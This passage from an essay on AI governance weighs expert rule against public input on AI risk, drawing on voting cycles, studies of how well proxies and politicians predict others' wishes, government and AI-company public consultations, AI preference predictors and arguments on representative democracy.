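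Only the translator can waive her own objection, which gives her a special kind of authority. If she agrees to run a 4% risk in return for a payment, the owner has her permission. An economist who shows that she ought to agree has not obtained her permission. But she can't waive anyone else's claim or decide alone what the electrician should get, and she has an obvious interest in a large payment for herself.

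Affected people therefore seem to have an equal claim to be heard on how to share gains and dangers among everyone, but no special authority. Their claim comes from their equality, not their knowledge, and AI specialists have no better claim. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about 24 risks, one of which includes an "unfair distribution of benefits". Experts can forecast how unequal the distribution will be, but they need a moral principle to call it unfair. Many people who work for AI companies also own shares in them, which puts them in the owner's position.

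They may also favour one principle more than other people do. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a large fraction of people involved in AI development lean towards utilitarianism. If that is true, leaving decisions about AI to them would favour the greatest total welfare, even though no one else had agreed to that principle. Ethicists could not easily settle the matter either, if Viehoff is right that people can recognise a moral expert only by relying on their own moral views.

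### When everyone's ranking is known

Even complete knowledge of what everyone wants may not produce a collective answer. People could rank the three options for the drug model that could also help someone make a virus differently. A patient in a small town wants the medicines as soon as possible. A nurse near an approved hospital wants them too, but fears what would happen if anyone could use the model. A father in a remote village would rather wait, but if the model is released, he wants everyone to have it, because restricting it to distant hospitals would expose his family to some of the danger without giving them any of the medicine.

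| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Release to everyone | Approved hospitals only | Wait |
| Nurse | Approved hospitals only | Wait | Release to everyone |
| Father | Wait | Release to everyone | Approved hospitals only |

The patient and the father prefer general release to restricted release. The patient and the nurse prefer restricted release to waiting. The nurse and the father prefer waiting to general release. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each person's ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

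Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the result, even if everyone votes honestly. If the three vote first between general and restricted release, general release wins and then loses to waiting. If they vote first between restricted release and waiting, restricted release wins and then loses to general release. If they vote first between general release and waiting, waiting wins and then loses to restricted release. A company that set the order and knew all three rankings could therefore get whichever outcome it wanted.

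Asking how strongly people feel might break the deadlock, because the patient may care far more about the medicine than the other two care about anything on the list. But somebody would have to compare the strength of her feelings with theirs, and adding up the results would mean adopting the principle of choosing the option with the greatest total.

Majority cycles don't arise in every group. If all three people judged the options only by how cautious each option is, nobody would put restricted release last, and one option would beat both of the others. The father puts it last because he also cares about who gets the medicine. Researchers have found few such cycles in real elections. Disputes over how to divide a benefit are especially likely to produce them, though, because a majority can always gain by taking someone else's share. Cycles are no argument for expert rule either, because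 an expert who knew every ranking would face the same three majorities.

### People who cannot speak or vote

More than a quarter of the world's people are children. Their parents know them well and have a strong motive to protect them. If an AI companion made a ten-year-old withdraw from her friends, a parent or teacher would probably notice before an engineer did. Adults who look after children therefore speak for them better than AI specialists do on the everyday effects of AI.

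They may be less reliable about when to launch superintelligence. By Bostrom's formula, a child with 70 years left should want to wait about 14 years, given the same starting risk and safety progress as in the table. Her grandfather, with ten years left, should want to wait four months, and only he can vote. Bostrom expects this to roughly balance out, because old people care about their grandchildren and younger people care about their parents. That may be true within many families, but a country's voters include people with no grandchildren, and nobody votes on a child's behalf.

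Decision-makers who are neither old nor ill may make the opposite mistake. Bostrom warns that if they always come from a group that would lose little by waiting for decades, each new generation may find its own reasons for delay. Expert rule would carry the same danger, because most AI specialists are of working age and well enough to work.

Nobody can ask future people what they want. Voters and experts can both guess that people born in 2100 would want to be healthy and free, but it is much harder to say whether extinction would wrong the people it prevented from existing. Bostrom separates a person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, from an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist. Much of his earlier work took the impersonal view and treated preventing extinction as an overwhelming priority. When he counts only people now alive, he favours moving quickly.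 People's knowledge of their own lives doesn't help them choose between these views.

Premise 2 therefore gives no reason to prefer voters to experts as representatives of future people. Experts may even have an advantage, since they can better estimate whether some kinds of damage would last for centuries. Some voters may still care about later generations. A majority of the Australians in SARA supported a fifty-year delay that many of them would not outlive, but they may have wanted only to avoid the danger themselves.

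Foreigners can express their interests, but they can't vote in the countries where companies build AI. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Suppose the owner and the electrician live there and the translator lives in Kenya. At a 4% risk, the owner could win the electrician's support by giving him 0.14 of her new consumption, without paying the translator anything. Both voters would understand their own interests, and their politicians would have good reason to serve them, but the translator would still bear the danger and end up poorer.

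A panel of experts could do better if it counted the translator equally, but nothing would force it to. Häggström thinks it is reasonable to ask for consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. That would at least count the translator's vote, but no existing institution could hold such a referendum. A treaty would be easier to arrange and would give Kenya's government some influence, but the translator would depend on that government to represent her.

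## Whether experts can learn people's interests without sharing power

A panel of experts that wanted to treat the translator fairly could ask her how losing a fifth of her income would affect her. It could also survey thousands of people in her position, invite public comments, or have an AI system predict what such people would say. If the panel learned enough from these methods, premise 3 would be false, because experts could take full account of people's interests while keeping all the power.

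### What relatives and doctors get wrong

Medicine has the most evidence on how well one person can judge what another wants, since relatives often have to choose for patients who can't speak. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of such choices. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that researchers in each study described situations to patients, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked which treatments they would want. The researchers then asked the person who would decide for each patient to predict the answers. The studies compared 19,526 answers from 2,595 pairs of people.

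Relatives correctly predicted patients' treatment wishes 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Tossing a coin would give the right answer to about half of these yes-or-no questions. Relatives chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. *I Wish I Knew* suggests that such conversations mainly make people less likely to admit that they don't know. However, the evidence on whether conversations help is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median agreement of 71% and includes two small studies in which relatives did better after hearing patients discuss their wishes.

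Even these figures can overstate how well relatives know patients' wishes, because proxies can score well on average while almost never recognizing the patients whose wishes are unusual. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients considered what they would want after a stroke, and their proxies were right 76.5% of the time overall. One question offered a choice between a drug that dissolves clots and a procedure that removes them. The proxies got 87% of these answers right, but 181 of the 200 patients didn't want the procedure, so anyone who guessed "no" for everybody would have scored 90.5%. The proxies identified two of the 19 patients who did want it.

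Doctors also misjudge what patients want. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012) reports that doctors thought 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, while only 7% did. Doctors thought 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, compared with 59% who did. In the article's hypothetical case, Susan, a 78-year-old woman with heart failure, accepts her doctor's advice to have a breast removed. She bitterly regrets the operation after learning that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. Her doctor never finds out. The hospital would have opened an inquiry if a laboratory had mixed up her samples, but nobody investigates a mistake about what a patient wanted.

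These studies are weaker evidence for premise 3 than they look. The relatives and doctors failed when they guessed what the patients wanted, but the researchers found out by asking, and the patients didn't need any power over the researchers to answer. A defender of expert rule can agree that experts should ask people what they want rather than guess.

Asking once may not be enough, though, because people often change their minds when they learn more. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* describes a Toronto trial in which 75% of heart patients wanted surgery under ordinary care, but only 58% did after using a guide to the risks and benefits. An expert who surveyed uninformed patients would have recorded preferences that many of them would have dropped after learning more. This supports Bhatia's case for discussion, but not for sharing the final decision.

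Decision-makers also have to act on what they hear. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the treatment orders in medical records matched patients' expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time. This shows that a patient can state a clear wish without it reaching the person who writes the orders, though not that the doctors ignored their patients, since some may never have asked.

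### Politicians who guess wrong about their voters

If power gives people a reason to learn what others want, elected politicians should be good at it. Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues tested this in *Inaccurate Politicians* by asking 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland what percentage of people supported various policies, then comparing their answers with surveys. The results for estimates of the general public's views come from 488 politicians, since the Swiss estimated only what their own parties' voters wanted.

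| | Politicians | Ordinary citizens | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 17.6 | 20.9 | 29 to 32 |
| Policies out of 8 on which they misjudged what the majority wanted | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |

About 70% of the politicians' mistakes about what the majority wanted involved policies on which at least 60% of the public agreed. They did no better with their own parties' voters, misjudging the level of support by about 20 percentage points.

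*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) found, in 3,765 surveys from 2012 and 2014, that American politicians of both parties usually overestimated how conservative their constituents were, by over 20 points on issues such as gun control. Broockman and Skovron suspected that politicians were hearing from an unrepresentative group, because Republican citizens were more likely than Democrats to contact them. *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) found the same bias in four other countries. Later work hasn't supported the idea that differences in who contacts politicians explain the bias.

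Some of the error may come from how researchers ask. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, asked 788 local politicians in Canada to draw the whole spread of their constituents' views from left to right instead of naming one average position. This halved the conservative bias in their estimates. The politicians tended to start with constituents whose views were close to their own, which suggests they partly projected their own opinions onto everyone else. Researchers interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* describe a similar tendency among elites in general. An AI engineer who would accept a 5% risk of catastrophe may likewise assume that most people would.

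These findings are a problem for opponents of expert rule. Although the politicians had to face voters, they did only about three points better than citizens with nothing at stake. An unelected regulator who commissioned a good survey would know public opinion better than a member of parliament who relied on instinct. Elections may still give politicians a reason to act on people's interests, as Malcolm argues, but they don't remove the need to ask people what they think.

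### Three governments ask about AI

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares public consultations on AI by the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia. The United States asked about open model weights, the files that anyone can download to run a model. Colombia asked about a draft plan for ethical and sustainable adoption of AI, and Australia asked how to support responsible AI.

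| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comments | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) |
| What followed | A report that didn't show how comments had affected it | A final plan six days later, with the draft's structure and content intact | A reply to the main concerns and a temporary group of expert advisers |

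About one American in a million took part in the US government's consultation, which asked nine main questions and 52 further ones. Most respondents answered only a few. In Colombia, one respondent had trouble finding the document the ministry wanted comments on. Australia made more of an effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and a series of round-table meetings. Its consultation also overlapped with the publication of the official inquiry into Robodebt, which may have made people more willing to respond.

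Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which published what it had heard and said how it would respond. A government can listen carefully to a suggestion and still have good reasons to reject it, so the number of changes is a poor measure of listening. But if Colombia's plan stayed essentially the same, officials can hardly have given the 73 responses much weight in six days. Even in Australia, the clearest result was that more experts advised the government.

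People who respond to such requests are rarely typical of the public. In the United States, anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, but officials can infer little from that about what the public wants. A representative survey would avoid this problem, but it collects answers only to questions that somebody thought to ask. The Cumbrian farmers' warning about penned sheep wouldn't have appeared in a survey about caesium. Open comments can reveal such unexpected information if the people who have it hear about the consultation and somebody reads what they write.

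### What AI companies have asked, and what they haven't

AI companies have run their own exercises with more representative groups. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. They used Polis, an online platform for finding statements supported by people who otherwise disagree.

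Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the organisers turned the results into 75 principles and compared them with Anthropic's existing 58. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers then trained an experimental model on the public's principles. The model showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on other tests. So ordinary people's answers can change how a model behaves without making it less capable.

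OpenAI has done something similar with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) later reported a survey of over 1,000 people around the world. Those surveyed mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI made some changes where they disagreed. OpenAI wrote that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, but it decided for itself which disagreements would lead to changes.

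Anthropic also kept the final decision. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the character that "Anthropic wants" its model to have. In a much larger survey about AI in general, conducted in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 48% of nearly 52,000 Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while 64% feared that it would take people's jobs.

The exercises about chatbot rules covered how a model should behave in use, but not whether the company should release it, what probability of catastrophe should stop the release, or how the company should compensate people who lose their jobs. Anthropic's survey of hopes and fears comes closer to these questions, but a respondent who hopes for a cure and fears for his job hasn't said how much danger he would accept to get the cure, or how long he would wait for it.

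Companies could easily ask such questions, as the Australian SARA survey did. Companies that don't may think the public can't give useful answers, or may not want a figure that critics could quote against them. Nobody outside a company can make it ask. Participants in the Polis exercise could add their own rules, but Anthropic had chosen the subject of the discussion.

This is better evidence for premise 3 than the studies of relatives and politicians. Experts can learn a great deal by asking people, but if they have all the power, they also choose the questions, and they may leave out the ones whose answers would restrict them most.

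### If a machine could predict the answers

AI may soon make asking people about their interests unnecessary for many purposes. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model predict each person's answers to survey questions. The predictions were right about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time, so the model did roughly 85% as well as they did. Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably do better now.

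Other systems write statements for whole groups. People describe their views in their own words, and a language model drafts several statements that the group might accept. The system then predicts how each person would rank the drafts and uses those predictions to pick one. When Google DeepMind tested such a system in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

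If such systems became almost perfect, an agency could find out in an afternoon what every patient, nurse and parent in the country would say about the drug model, including what they would say after reading a fair account of the evidence. People would still experience their own lives firsthand, but this would no longer give them an advantage, because the agency could look up whatever they would have told it. Premise 2 would fail, and so would one of the main arguments against expert rule.

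A predictor that is right about 90% of people might still be wrong about nearly everyone with unusual needs, just as the proxies recognized only two of the 19 patients who wanted the procedure. Patients who live hours from an approved hospital could be in that position. A predictor also relies on what people have already said or done, so it can miss recent changes in their lives. If a hospital closed last week, its patients would know before the closure appeared in the data. Better data and frequent new interviews would reduce both problems, but the system would then depend on asking people.

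Sometimes people have not yet formed the answer that experts are trying to predict. The women in Ithaca, for example, recognized their shared problem only by talking to one another. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue more generally that preferences depend on the setting in which people form them, and that a group has no single, pre-existing will to measure. They would use AI summaries to help people reflect and find common ground, but warn against using the summaries to make binding decisions or to justify decisions afterwards.

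Their argument is less convincing for questions that have an answer before anybody discusses them, such as whether a particular patient could travel three hours to a hospital. How a country should weigh her life against a danger to everyone may have no answer until people discuss it. A defender of prediction could reply that a machine might simulate the discussion too, and Revel and Pénigaud mention proposals to align AI systems with the conclusions of simulated citizens' assemblies. But researchers could only find out whether a simulated assembly reaches the same conclusion as a real one by holding some real ones, and they would have to keep holding them because the issues and the people change.

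AI can also help people speak for themselves. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of essays, one of which suggests that AI could turn people's everyday experiences into arguments that officials would take seriously. The essay also warns that AI can introduce bias and false information. A data worker could use such a tool to write to a regulator and correct the draft before sending it, which she couldn't do with a prediction of her interests that she never saw.

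A perfect prediction of people's interests wouldn't give a company's managers a reason to act on it if the people they harmed couldn't remove them. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), a computer interviews one voter and then decides who will govern. People who think the computer made a mistake can't vote against it, however accurate it is.

People who choose for patients seem to see this difference. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced proxies about software that would predict an unconscious patient's wishes. Twenty-one supported the idea, but the proxies wanted to decide how to use the predictions. Some worried that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. This is a small group, and leaving proxies in control might not always be good for patients, since relatives make many mistakes. But their worry about hospitals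 is reasonable, because whoever pays for the care would have an interest in what the software predicted.

### Arrangements in between

Several ways of giving people some power or influence fall between expert rule and a referendum on every model. They differ in what decision-makers can learn from them and in how much reason they give decision-makers to use what they learn.

| Arrangement | What decision-makers learn | Their reason to act on it |
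|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | What people who follow the issue want to say | Weak, unless they must publish a reply |
| Representative survey | First reactions to fixed questions | Weak, though published results can embarrass them |
| Citizens' assembly | What a varied group thinks after studying the issue | Weak, unless they must adopt or answer its proposals |
| Elected oversight of an expert agency | Whether voters like the results they have noticed | Strong for harms that appear before an election |
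| Veto for an affected group | What that group would refuse, and often why | Strong, but only for that group |

A citizens' assembly chooses ordinary people by lottery, pays them to study a question with help from specialists, and asks them for a recommendation. Its members can therefore consider how much risk is worth accepting in more depth than people answering a ten-minute survey can. But an assembly may miss small groups. If one person in a thousand labels data for an AI company, a random assembly of 150 people has only a 14% chance of including any of them. Organisers can invite data workers as witnesses, but only if someone has already recognised that the decision affects them.

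A veto forces decision-makers to find out what the group would accept before they can go ahead, but it also gives the group a reason to exaggerate. The translator has nothing to gain by misleading a researcher who can't change her income. If she could block the AI system, she might try to get a larger payment by claiming that a 20% loss would ruin her. Sharing power can therefore make people's reports less accurate, which Premise 3 doesn't take into account. This is one reason to collect some information through surveys that don't decide anything directly.

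### Representative democracy as a kind of expert rule

Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, argue that people don't have to choose between democracy and expert rule. In a representative democracy, a small number of people govern. If the institutions work well, those people will be more competent than ordinary voters, which makes the system a form of epistocracy.

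One of their reasons is that holding office changes people's incentives. A single vote among millions almost never decides anything, so a voter has little reason to study AI policy. A legislator's vote is far more likely to be decisive, which gives her a reason to learn. She also has the motive that Malcolm describes, because voters can remove her. Landa and Pevnick think both the decisive vote and the threat of removal are necessary, and that someone with neither may do less harm than someone who has a decisive vote but answers to nobody. The head of an AI company is close to that position, although investors, customers and courts can restrain him.

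Their other reason is that voters can replace a poor leader with a better one, and over many elections they should make fewer and smaller mistakes. Neither reason requires everyone to agree in advance on who the experts are, a requirement that many other forms of expert rule fail to meet. Estlund's worry about hidden biases also becomes less serious, because voters who see that a biased group is governing badly can vote it out.

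Landa and Pevnick describe what well-designed institutions could do, and they admit that many existing ones fall short. They are also sceptical about some alternatives. An assembly that considers only AI can't judge whether money for AI safety would do more good in hospitals, or whether the people who lose from its decision have already lost from several others. This is a good reason not to let such an assembly make the final decision, but parliament could weigh its advice against everything else.

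They also doubt that citizens can set the aims and leave the means to officials, as Christiano proposes. Citizens might ask for fewer innocent deaths and get a law that bans both handguns and abortion, though many of them consider the freedoms it removes important in themselves. Citizens also can't easily tell whether officials have done their best. If an agency reports that a model carries a 0.8% risk when the legal limit is 1%, voters can't check the figure themselves.

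Landa and Pevnick propose that voters judge results. People can notice that the economy is doing badly without knowing how to fix it. If a benefits system wrongly cut off thousands of people, or employers stopped hiring graduates, voters would eventually notice and could punish the government.

Judging leaders by results works much less well for catastrophes. Landa and Pevnick suggest that highly educated leaders might be biased, for example by tolerating more risk, and expect voters to remove such leaders when the results disappoint them. But a government that accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe every year would have a 96% chance of avoiding one over a four-year term. Its voters would see new medicines and a growing economy, while a more cautious government would have less to show them. Fear of blame might still make some officials careful, but voters who judged only by results would usually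 re-elect the government that took the risk.

Voters would therefore have to judge the risk itself before anything went wrong. A government could help by publishing the limit it had set, the agency's estimate for each model and every serious near miss, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Parliament could set that limit after hearing from a citizens' assembly, and dismiss the head of an agency that ignored it. Judging risk would be harder for voters than judging results, and Landa and Pevnick warn that voters who follow policy without understanding it well can push politicians into popular mistakes. Voters would also still need specialists to tell them whether a model had stayed within the limit.
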